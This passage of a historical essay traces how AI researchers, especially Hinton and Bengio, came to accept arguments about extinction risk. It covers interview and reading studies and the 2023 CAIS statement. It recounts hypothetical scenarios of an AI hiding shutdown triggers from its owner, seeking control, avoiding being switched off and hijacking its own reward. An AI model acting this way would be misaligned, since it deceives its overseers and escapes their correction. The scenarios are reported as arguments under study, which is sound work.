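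| Schulman | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | "Current work in AI Alignment" | 6–7 | – | 4–7 |
| Cotra | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred material aimed at a machine learning audience, which tended to be written by machine learning researchers and was more technical and less philosophical. In written comments, participants similarly asked to hear from AI researchers, disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear, and wanted authors to be realistic and offer empirical evidence. Texts by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, which field-builders admired, ranked lowest.

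The philosopher came last, but the three people in the ranking who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came first, fourth and sixth, a wide spread for people with such similar standing, and a neuroscientist ranked above Russell and two of those three. Content explains the order at least as well as standing does. One reader pointed out that Steinhardt's series makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment. Its main idea is that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, which a researcher can accept without worrying about extinction. Carlsmith and Cotra argued directly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Gates's talk fits this explanation less well, since it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, but it did so by reporting what other machine learning researchers thought.

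The small sample limits what can be concluded from the ratings. Another reader calculated that Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, with a standard error of 0.2 for each. If there were no real difference between two texts, a gap that large would occur by chance about 29% of the time. By the same calculation, two texts would have to differ by nearly 0.6 of a point before chance became an unlikely explanation. This treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people. The same people rated both texts, so a test comparing each reader's two scores might detect a smaller gap. The differences between neighbours in the table therefore mean little, though Steinhardt's lead over Carlsmith is more credible.

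The larger problem is that the study included only one philosopher, which more participants would not have solved. Nobody can tell whether readers marked down Carlsmith's talk because of his profession, his subject or the talk itself. The participants also saw the authors' names and read the texts in a fixed order, with Carlsmith's right after Steinhardt's. They knew that Gates, who was paying them, had given one of the talks.

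In the discussion under *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one reader proposed swapping the names, so that some participants would read Cotra's essay under the name of an eminent machine learning researcher. This would have separated the effect of the writer's reputation from the effect of the content. Gates agreed that perceived expertise seemed important, but said they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers to run the experiment. Participants were also not asked whether they had changed their minds about existential risk, so a researcher could have enjoyed Steinhardt's posts and agreed with them without becoming more worried.

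A third reader objected to the whole project. He thought that asking which presentation works best assumed the arguments were right and only the framing was wrong. Many of the participants seemed to know the basic case and reject it, and he wanted to know why.

### What 97 researchers objected to

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences the year before. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the conversations took 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom, and Gates paid the participants. Gates explained in a comment that the invitations did not mention AI safety, and that so few people replied that the sample leaned towards friendly people. About two thirds of the participants worked in universities, and doctoral students were the largest group.

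Gates described an AI that is a company's chief executive. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to express such wishes fully in mathematics. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Later in the scenario, the AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, so it leaves anything that might prompt a shutdown out of a one-page memo to its owner. Gates then asked about the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off, which is part of instrumental convergence.

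For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point that it was valid. Many of these opinions were not firm, since at least 18 of those who accepted the argument about designers' intentions also called it invalid at another point in the conversation. But 30 of the 55 had not heard of AI alignment before, and they accepted the central step of the warning the first time they heard it, from a neuroscientist they had never met, about nine months before ChatGPT was released.

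Researchers who rejected the argument about intentions often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or would test systems before releasing them. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, so machines might be no more dangerous to people than people already are to one another. The most common objections to the argument about shutdown were that nobody would design a system's objective that way and that people or other AI systems would oversee the system. Seventeen researchers thought misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

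None of the common objections concerned the source of the arguments, but Gates had given people little reason to complain about it, since the standard wording named neither Bostrom nor anyone else. Six researchers mentioned paperclips, from Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which a machine turns everything into them, so a few had probably recognised where the ideas came from. Participants in the reading study, who could see who wrote the texts, asked to hear from AI researchers, while Gates's interviewees objected to the arguments themselves. This is weak evidence that names mattered, because the interviews and the readings also differed in length, format and content.

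Expectations about advanced AI made a clearer difference. About three quarters of the interviewees thought it would arrive eventually, but only 32% of those gave a date within 50 years. People who thought it would never arrive were less likely to accept either argument. Their most common reason for ruling it out was that they could not see current progress leading to it, and better systems could remove that doubt.

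### Agreement without much change in work

By 2022, a researcher could publish on AI safety without embarrassment, and over half of a friendly sample accepted the main argument in conversation. Few of them changed their work as a result. Gates asked 55 of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment, and 13 expressed interest, almost all on condition that they learned more, found a specific question or had better incentives. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to most of the participants. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. None of the 12 was among the 13 who had expressed interest in working on alignment.

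Hobbhahn also saw that people agreed safety was a serious problem but rarely did anything about it, and often preferred to redescribe their existing research as safety work. He attributed this largely to careers, since doctoral students need publications and safety was a small field that many academics considered unserious. This part of the field-builders' diagnosis holds up well, because more respectable papers would make the field easier to join. It also shows a drawback of Hendrycks's approach. Someone can study backdoors because the problem is interesting without accepting the warning about AI risk, so a count of safety papers would not show how many researchers accept it.

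It is less clear whether senior researchers were harder to persuade. Hobbhahn found professors and postdocs the most dismissive, though he talked to only a handful of professors. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. In Gates's interviews, however, people who accepted both arguments had notably higher h-indexes, a measure of how often others cite a researcher's papers. An h-index reflects success as well as age, so these findings could all be true.

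Hobbhahn thought that his conversations had become much easier over about three years, and he gave several possible reasons. He might have become a better speaker, and as a doctoral student he now had more standing. He could also cite work by academics of some reputation, which fits the messenger explanation. But he also thought that AI had improved enough for people to picture the danger. When a reader asked which senior academics took him seriously, he said it depended strongly on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon or saw it as another wave of hype, though he warned that his sample was too small to generalise from.

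Concern had also begun to grow among researchers more widely. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that between the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the share of researchers who gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, rose from 3% to 9%. Krueger had hoped that the paper and the workshops would win the field over, but says that they did not, and that large language models eventually changed it.

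Researchers from inside deep learning had presented the problem for six years, and most of their colleagues had carried on as before. This counts against the simple explanation that researchers only needed to hear the arguments from people in their own field. But Amodei and Olah were not yet famous, Steinhardt was still a doctoral student in 2016, and the paper they wrote together left out human extinction. Perhaps researchers needed to hear about extinction in plain words from someone whose judgement they had trusted for decades. By the autumn of 2022, neither Hinton nor Bengio had said anything like that in public.

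## Late 2022 to mid-2023: why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Hinton emailed Roger Grosse, another AI researcher at the University of Toronto. Grosse told the New Statesman that Hinton was concerned about the rate of progress and saw a good chance that humanity would end within 20 years. Hinton says their conversation encouraged him to leave Google and speak out.

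Hinton resigned from Google on 31 March 2023, and the *New York Times* broke the news on 1 May. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) interviewed him in London just afterwards. Hinton said that at 75 he found technical work harder because he had to remember so many details. He also wanted to praise Google, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He had noticed, too, that employees censor themselves without being told to. He thought Google had behaved responsibly by holding back its chatbots until Microsoft's backing of ChatGPT left it no choice but to compete, and he was not leaving in protest.

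### What changed for Hinton

When Lazarus asked what had changed his mind, Hinton described Google's large language model PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. Explaining an unfamiliar joke requires working out what a listener expects and how the last line upsets that expectation. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, Hinton had believed brains were better than the programs he wrote to imitate them. He now thought digital intelligence might be better, and that if it was, it would replace people.

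Hinton still thought, as he had in 2015, that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, but he had given up his forecast of 2070 at the earliest. He told the New Statesman that he had always expected AI to catch up with the brain, but not so quickly, and that the speed had made the problem urgent. When the interviewer asked why a date of 2070 had not been alarming enough, he replied that people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetimes than about what comes later.

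### Why machines might learn faster than people

Hinton explained his reasoning in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May, *Two Paths to Intelligence*. In his abstract (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), he compared digital computers with low-power analog hardware, where each machine, like each brain, has its own physical quirks.

A neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Training changes them a little at a time. Suppose 1,000 computers run identical copies of one network, and each copy reads different pages. Each computer works out a small change to the weights, and then every copy applies the average:

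new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change 1,000) / 1,000

If training would raise a weight by 0.4 in one of two copies of a model and lower it by 0.2 in the other, both copies apply the average and raise it by 0.1. The copies are then identical again, and each has learned something from pages that only the other read. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if, whenever one of 10,000 people learned something, all of them immediately knew it (Fortune, 2023).

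This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No connection in one person's brain corresponds exactly to a connection in another's, so a physicist could not help a student by handing over a list of her connection strengths. She has to talk, and the student has to adjust his own brain until he gives similar answers, a process Hinton calls slow and painful. Bengio later estimated that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. Hinton thought that ChatGPT had roughly a trillion connections. Describing a change to each of them in speech, with a single bit per connection, would take more than 800 years.

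Another disadvantage of analog hardware is that it is "mortal", as Hinton put it. Its knowledge depends on one physical device and is lost when that device breaks, whereas the weights of a digital network can run on a new machine. But digital networks use far more energy. Hinton said the brain runs on about 30 watts, and Bengio estimated that the computers training a leading language model use around a million watts.

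Hinton also thought that the machines might have a better way of learning than the brain. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that, two days after the *Times* interview, Hinton told a conference that these models have far fewer connections than a person but know a thousand times as much. He also estimated that the brain has 100 trillion connections, a hundred times as many as ChatGPT. If both figures were right, the machine would store 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. The comparison is very rough, because the brain also uses its connections to see, walk and recognise faces, and nobody knows how to count that as knowledge. But it helps explain why he came to think that backpropagation, the method that works out how each connection contributed to an error, might work better than whatever the brain does.

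As long as Hinton thought that brains learned better than machines, he could expect machines to stay behind until somebody discovered how brains do it, which might take decades. If digital learning is already better, more data and computing power might be enough without that discovery. Musto reported for Fox News that Hinton told NPR he had long thought machines with general intelligence were 30 to 50 years away, and that they might now be only five. He told Lazarus that machines might become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years".

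None of the engineering was new. In "How Rogue AIs may Arise", Bengio cited a 2012 paper by Google researchers on training one network across many computers. Hinton joined Google the following year, and he must have known for a decade that copies of a network could share what they learned. The new evidence was what the copies could do after learning. PaLM and ChatGPT convinced Hinton that this kind of learning produced understanding, but LeCun saw the same systems and disagreed. Hinton told the New Statesman that their whole dispute was about whether ChatGPT understands what it says.

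Fast learning alone does not make a machine dangerous, so Hinton also had to explain why one would act against people. He expected that people would let AI systems set their own subgoals, because this makes them more efficient, and that the systems would soon learn that more control helps with everything else. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up. This is the instrumental convergence argument, though neither Lazarus nor Brown quotes Hinton using the term or naming Bostrom. When the New Statesman asked whether people could switch off a threatening machine, he answered, as Bostrom had in his TED talk, that they would depend on it by then.

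He added an argument from evolution. If several advanced systems existed and one began copying itself, the best copier would displace the others, and being kind to people might not help it win. A single power-seeking system would be enough to start this competition, but the argument holds only if systems can copy themselves freely, which their owners would have good reasons to prevent.

Lazarus pressed Hinton for the probability that AI would wipe out billions of people. Hinton did not want to give a number, but said, in what he called a sloppy summary of Pascal, that with two possibilities and very little understanding one should say 50 percent. That answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. If "people lose control but survive" counted as a third, the same rule would put extinction at one in three. Readers can learn little from his 50 percent about how he weighed the evidence,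 and it is a mistake to treat it as an expert's estimate.

### What Bengio had read, and why he set it aside

Bengio had met the argument many times before. In 2015, Krueger replied to him on the laboratory's mailing list with a passage on instrumental convergence, copied from the research agenda that came with the Future of Life Institute's letter. Bengio used a version of that step himself eight years later, but in a 2017 TED talk he still urged his audience to "set aside your fears", because machines were very far from mastering the world as well as a two-year-old does.

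Bengio later read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI. In his August 2023 post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says that the book made him more aware of existential risk and that he understood its argument about machines whose behaviour does not match human intentions. He carried on with his work anyway, and admits to "looking the other way".

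Bengio's earlier reasons for not focusing on the dangers of human-level AI were much like those that Andrew Ng and others had given in 2015. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he could hardly feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. Because human-level AI was remote, he also supposed that it would work differently from current methods, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. He was glad that some people studied the problem, but he focused on harms that seemed nearer. He helped start the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI in 2017 and led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, from 2020 to 2022.

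None of these reasons depended on who was making the argument. Bengio had accepted the logic of the book-length case made by Russell, a highly regarded computer scientist. Bengio says he was waiting for a reason to think the danger was near, and he doesn't mention distrusting philosophers.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found them. He was especially interested in slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2. He had been trying for years to build it into neural networks, and the incoherent answers he got suggested that ChatGPT was still far from having it.

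Over the next month or two Bengio grew more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he and many others had not expected, and they usually at least appeared to reason. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at this. He thought its designers had probably made no fundamental changes and had only used more computing power and more or better data. Yet several researchers, including Bengio, had published arguments that networks like these lacked some ingredient that system 2 requires.

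GPT-4 may still have lacked something needed for human-level AI, but Bengio had been working for more than two years on a method that might supply it, and he now thought that method could be enough. He changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, which was high for someone who had just been badly surprised.

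The shorter forecast removed most of his reasons for waiting. Dangerous AI might now arrive within a few years, before society had enjoyed the benefits he had counted on. If dangerous systems were likely to be larger versions of existing ones, researchers could also study how to control them. He began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to guarantee that an AI agent would stay under control.

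He also worried about misuse. A user could very cheaply turn an apparently harmless model to malicious purposes through prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Programs such as Auto-GPT, which repeatedly prompts a language model to pursue a goal on the internet, showed that a chatbot could become an agent with little extra work.

Hinton's influence on Bengio came fairly late. Bengio says his concern grew through the winter and spring, and in March, before Hinton publicly left Google, he signed the letter asking for a halt to more advanced systems. He credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture in May with clearly explaining why a machine that matched human intelligence would automatically exceed it. The lecture gave him a better argument for an opinion he already largely held. However, nobody has published what the two men said in private that winter, and Hinton commented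 on a draft of Bengio's post in May.

### Bengio's argument beside Bostrom's

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the post Hinton commented on, Bengio reasons from the premise that "brains are biological machines" to the claim that someone could build a catastrophic AI once the principles of superintelligence are known. He gives several routes to that outcome. In one, people ask an AI to fix climate change without being clear enough about what counts as harm, and it designs a virus that kills much of the human population because people are the main obstacle to its goal. In another, which resembles drug addiction, an AI finds a way to feed itself its own reward and from then on acts mainly to keep the reward coming, whatever people tell it.

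Bengio also compares AI systems to companies. Society wants companies to provide useful goods, but that is hard to write down, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. A powerful company then finds loopholes or lobbies for laws that suit it, and its managers may pollute and pay the fine because that is cheaper than obeying the law. This danger is easier to picture than Bostrom's machine with electrodes, because people have seen companies do these things. The comparison also slightly weakens the argument that AI could cause extinction, since governments have restrained many companies, if slowly. Bengio replies that an AI could be smarter than the largest company and would not need people to carry out its plans.

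The table compares the main premises of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with those of Bengio's post.

| Premise | Bostrom, 2014 | Bengio, May 2023 | Shared or new? | Whom Bengio credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine can match human intelligence | Accepts it | Accepts it, because brains are biological machines | Shared | The consensus among biologists |
| It would then far surpass people | Machines design better machines | Copies pool what they learn | Shared conclusion, different main reason | Engineers who train networks across many computers |
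| High intelligence can go with harmful goals | Argues for it | Takes it for granted | Shared | Nobody |
| Many different goals lead to a search for control | Calls it instrumental convergence | Calls control an instrumental goal or subgoal | Shared | AI safety research in general |
| Makers will struggle to specify safe goals | Uses thought experiments | Adds companies and evaded chatbot restrictions | Shared, with new evidence | Two decades of AI safety work, including Russell |
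| An AI without goals of its own would be safe | Doubts it | Considers it the safest kind | Disputed | His own earlier writing and a 2017 paper on oracles |
| Someone may build a rogue AI on purpose | Gives it little weight | Considers it the fastest route | New emphasis | Nobody |
| Competition favours more autonomous systems | Warns of races between projects | Compares it to evolution | Shared, with new emphasis | Hendrycks |

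Most of Bengio's premises were already in Bostrom's 2014 book, so he did not need a new argument to become worried. Where he departs from Bostrom, it is usually because of something that had happened since. For example, users had needed only a few months to get ChatGPT to break OpenAI's rules, which made the difficulty of controlling a machine's behaviour look less hypothetical.

Bengio did not credit Bostrom with the main argument. His references include Russell's book but not *Superintelligence*. The only work by Bostrom he cites is a 2019 paper, *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, for an idea he rejects, a global dictatorship that watches every citizen to prevent catastrophe. He thinks such a government would mainly protect its own power. Philosophers did play a small part. Stuart Armstrong, the oracle paper's first author, worked at Bostrom's institute, and Bengio thanks two philosophers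 at his own university, Jonathan Simon and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, for comments on the draft. He also thanks his former student Krueger, but does not say that Krueger had argued for much of this since 2015.

Bostrom's ideas therefore probably reached Bengio largely through computer scientists, above all Russell, as one would expect if it mattered who delivered them. But Bengio had encountered the ideas by 2019, and they had not changed what he did.

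Bengio's argument, like the earlier ones it draws on, also leaves out that people facing a rogue AI would by then have powerful AI systems of their own. LeCun had said in 2016 that engineers could build a specialised AI to destroy a dangerous one. Bengio would presumably reply that nobody yet knows how to make the defending systems safe either. In the post he claims only that a rogue AI *could* be built, and argues that this possibility justifies heavy spending on prevention.

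In his August post, Bengio supports this kind of caution with another story about the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio borrowed the comparison from Allan Dafoe, who with Russell had replied to Etzioni in 2016. By Szilard's reasoning, a scientist can call for strong precautions against a catastrophe without claiming that it is likely.

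### How far to trust the two accounts

Both men say that better systems changed their minds, which supports the capability explanation. But people often misremember why they came to believe something, and a scientist may prefer to say that the evidence changed than to admit he had ignored a good argument for years. Bengio himself writes that cognitive biases are most likely at work in his own thinking.

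Published accounts of Bengio's change of mind differ in some details. TIME described his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", but Bengio recalled that he first looked for mistakes and was impressed only over a month or two. Later in 2023 he wrote in the *Globe and Mail* that his apprehension "steadily grew" over the year, as VentureBeat reported. The gradual version seems more reliable, since he gave it twice in his own words. The BBC also ran a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, a word he says he never used, and the New Statesman repeated it.

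Hinton's accounts vary more. Fortune reported that he had told the *Times* he regretted his life's work, but he told Lazarus the same week, "I don't really have regrets." He gave both interviewers the excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He also told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat of extinction, although in 2015 he had told Bostrom that he was in the hopeless camp. Perhaps he meant that he had done nothing about it. After the Cambridge lecture, LeCun similarly wrote that Hinton had started thinking about these things only a couple of months earlier. Hinton had only recently shortened his forecast, but he had already considered the danger by 2015.

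Hinton's forecasts also shifted. In March 2023 he said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and soon afterwards he told NPR that he had long expected it in 30 to 50. In April 2025, according to PPC Land, he told CBS that AI had developed faster than he had thought and gave a range of 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044. The 5 to 20 years he had mentioned to Lazarus meant 2028 to 2043, so his range had moved a year later even though he was saying that progress had sped up. These forecasts were impressions, too rough to support much calculation.

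The evidence from before the publicity is better. Grosse, describing the February email a few months later, gave the rate of progress as Hinton's reason, and in February Hinton had no public position to defend. Bengio's dismissive remarks of 2015 and 2017 are on record, so the evidence that he changed his mind doesn't depend on his memory. Some of his admissions are also unflattering, which makes them less likely to be invented. He calls himself "wrong and short-sighted" for ignoring how people might misuse his work, and says he had an argument for existential risk in front of him and set it aside.

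The accounts are less useful for deciding what would have happened otherwise. If Bengio had never read Russell or argued with Krueger, he might have seen ChatGPT only as a triumph for his field. He gives some weight to feelings, writing that his 20-month-old grandson is very present in his thoughts, but feelings do not seem to have been decisive. In 2019 he accepted Russell's argument intellectually but had not digested it emotionally, and he did not change course. Hinton said almost the same about himself in 2023, telling the New Statesman that he believed his warning intellectually but not emotionally, yet he left his job and spoke out. Unlike Bengio in 2019, Hinton expected advanced AI to arrive soon.

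Hinton and Bengio both gave a range of 5 to 20 years, but they were reading and listening to each other by May 2023, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

### How other colleagues reacted

Krueger, who credits large language models with changing the field, had a similar change of mind to Hinton and Bengio, but much earlier. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away until late 2012, when he took Hinton's online course on neural networks. The course demonstrated a network that wrote text a letter at a time. Most of the text was rambling, but it included plausible new words that the network had made up. This led Krueger to cut his estimate to a couple of decades and decide to join a deep learning laboratory. Hinton did not publicly warn that the technology might end humanity until more than ten years later.

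Grosse gave a similar account to the New Statesman. For most of his 17-year career, he said, progress had seemed so slow that it hardly made sense to talk about human-level AI. Then each new generation of language models improved in a very regular way as developers added data and computing power, and he came to see their remaining faults as matters of degree. He thought nobody could dismiss the risks out of hand any longer, and that anyone who wanted to dismiss them needed to argue more precisely why the systems were safe. His conversation with Hinton in February may have influenced him, but the reason he gave was the systems' progress.

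Others saw the same progress and drew different conclusions. Michael Luck, who directed an AI institute at King's College London, agreed that engineers had moved far ahead of scientific understanding, but said existential risk was not the most pressing question. He was more concerned about biased systems that companies already used to sort job applications and approve loans. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and then chief scientist at OpenAI, was worried, according to Hinton, but did not think OpenAI would solve the problem by stopping its research.

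David Barber, who ran the AI centre at University College London, had heard the arguments about runaway intelligence and said he did not get "a visceral sense of them", because "we don't give these systems the agency they would need". Etzioni had made much the same objection in 2015. A chatbot's mastery of language can be a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it doesn't answer this objection, since a system may reason well and still do nothing until somebody asks it a question. Bengio conceded in May 2023 that current language models had little or no agency, but cited Auto-GPT to show how easily that could change. In April 2025 Hinton, who had earlier spoken of what people might build, told CBS that AI agents were already more dangerous than systems that only answer questions, because they could act in the world.

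## May 2023: the one-sentence statement on extinction and who signed it

On 30 May 2023, five days after Hinton's Cambridge lecture, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction. In 22 words, its signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. Hinton's name came first on the list and Bengio's second. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. As Roose (2023) observed in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, this put them in the odd position of warning about a technology they were racing one another to build.

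The idea came from David Krueger, Bengio's former student, who later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement. He said extinction from AI had been a "taboo topic" for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, published the statement, asked academics to sign it, and explained it to reporters. In 2021 he had kept talk of extinction out of a paper for fear of putting academics off.

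### The pause letter and the shorter statement

Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the mild letter of 2015, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk, and warned of "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". Few people at the leading laboratories signed it, as that would have meant asking their own employers to stop.

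"We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks told Roose. He said that would dilute the message. He thought a short text could unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about which dangers mattered most and what to do about them.

The pause letter and the CAIS statement differed in substance as well as length, and people could sign one and reject the other. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic, describes Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who signed the pause letter because he worried about lost jobs and about companies taking people's data without consent. He then declined to sign the CAIS statement because he considered the idea that AI would wipe out humanity "anthropomorphic" and without a good basis in science. Bengio signed both, while Sam Altman of OpenAI supported only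 the statement, and his company went on building larger models.

Brena's choice shows why signatures on the pause letter and the CAIS statement cannot be added together. People who signed the letter had to think a six-month pause was wise, for whatever reason, while people who signed the statement had to take the risk of extinction seriously but could oppose every policy proposed to prevent it.

The sentence also gives no probability, and its signatories' estimates varied widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Fast Company that it sounds true whether you think the problem is more or less under control or expect advanced AI to "kill everyone by default". He called it "a tent large enough to include me". A commenter on CAIS's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that another signatory, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had just put the chance of doom at 2 percent. Yudkowsky and Aaronson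 could both sign without contradicting themselves. With 8 billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, which is good reason to want governments to work on preventing it.

Signatories also did not have to agree on how extinction would happen. A researcher who had never heard of instrumental convergence and worried only that terrorists might use AI to design a virus could sign in good conscience. Many of the doctoral students who told Marius Hobbhahn that they found misuse more plausible than a badly specified goal could have signed too.

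Another commenter found the sentence too weak. He argued that nuclear war cannot cause extinction, so the comparison understates the danger from AI. CAIS overstated the sentence in the headline of its press release, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that the two dangers deserve similar priority.

### How the organisers collected names

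CAIS first showed the statement to a few prominent AI experts, including Hinton, according to Roose. It then reached several large AI laboratories, where some employees signed. The Future of Life Institute helped by writing to people it knew. In late May, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, sent Brena an invitation with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks".

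The organisers evidently believed that names would persuade researchers, since the subject line lists names and not the topic. Brena is a small counterexample. He saw the names before the sentence and thought about signing, but still felt that "something was off about this one".

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) verified signatories by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). A sign-up form in CAIS material from 2024 has fields for a work email address, a title and an affiliation, and a box marked "I am an AI scientist". These checks make it unlikely that anyone added a famous person's name as a joke. They also took time, and a commenter on the announcement complained that CAIS had published no new signatures since at least the day before the launch, so anyone he persuaded to sign would not find their name on the list.

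### The list on the day after release

Roose correctly reported more than 350 signatories but wrongly described them as "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I." A copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) archived on 31 May has 376 names. CAIS sorted them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and most are in the second group. The table divides the names further by the job titles listed beside them.

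| Group on 31 May 2023 | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Scientists" who are professors | 103 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
| Other "AI Scientists" | 58 | Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever, Chris Olah |
| "Other Notable Figures" with philosophy in their title | 21 | David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett |
| "Other Notable Figures" with physics or astronomy in their title | 17 | Martin Rees |
| All remaining "Other Notable Figures" | 176 | Sam Altman, a former president of Estonia, the musician Grimes |
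| No label | 1 | Brian Tse, who runs an AI safety organisation |

About 63 of the 376 signatories, or one in six, worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including a few professors who also held a post there. Most headlines were about the company heads, but university staff made up a much larger part of the list.

The labels are only a rough guide to expertise. A director of product management at Google DeepMind is listed under AI Scientists, while an associate professor of computer science is listed under Other Notable Figures. Signatories could choose their own category on the later form, and if they could also do so in 2023, that would explain such oddities. Altman, who runs a company but is not a researcher, is listed under Other Notable Figures, while Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run companies and have also done research, are listed under AI Scientists.

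Hinton and Bengio are first on the list of signatories, followed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, and the top of the list seems to be ordered by fame and authority in the field. Stuart Russell, who had been making the argument publicly for ten years, is 22nd. Krueger is 53rd, and Hendrycks is 134th. Stephen Omohundro, whose 2008 papers gave Bostrom the idea behind instrumental convergence, is 155th. The musician Grimes is listed well above Yudkowsky, who is 277th and had been writing about the danger for longer than almost anyone.

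Philosophers made up a respectable share of the signatories, but CAIS did not put them forward. Chalmers, Dennett and Peter Railton are listed 44th to 46th. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, is 200th, next to his Oxford colleague William MacAskill. Neither man's title mentions philosophy, so the count of 21 philosophers is somewhat low. Peter Singer was not on the list on 31 May, but he appears in a later version of more than 600 names on the CAIS website. So does Joe Carlsmith, whose talk had come last in the reading test that Vael Gates ran with machine learning researchers.

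Bostrom appears in neither version, although he had done more than any other philosopher to make the argument known. Brownell reports that a racist email Bostrom had written in the 1990s became public in January 2023, and that he apologised for it. That might have made the organisers reluctant to ask him, or him reluctant to draw attention to himself, but both explanations are guesses.

### Who had changed their position, and who was missing

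Some of the signatories had avoided or played down the subject in earlier years. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had made light of an AI takeover in 2015, signed, as did five of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that had set extreme scenarios aside. They had changed what they endorsed in public, but not necessarily what they believed. Some of the five, such as Paul Christiano, had probably worried about extinction all along and thought a technical paper was the wrong place to say so.

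LeCun did not sign, and neither did the leaders of Meta, his employer, as CAIS pointed out in its press release. The later version does list a Meta research scientist. In 2015, the people reporters quoted most often on AI risk had been Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. Musk is missing from both versions, Gates signed after the release, and Hawking had died in 2018.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, also did not sign, although Andrew Barto, his co-author on the standard textbook on the subject, did. Sutton told Brownell that he had refused Bengio's invitation to sign the pause letter. He supposed that nobody asked him about the CAIS statement because his answer was obvious. Sutton had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said. He was "extremely disappointed" in Hinton and Bengio.

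Andrew Ng, who had compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, replied a week after the release in a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* He wrote that AI scientists he really respected had signed. Ng and Sutton were close to the signatories in standing and field, yet the signatures did not persuade them. Given such cases, the messenger explanation can hold only for the average researcher, or for people with less standing of their own.

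### How one signature can lead to others

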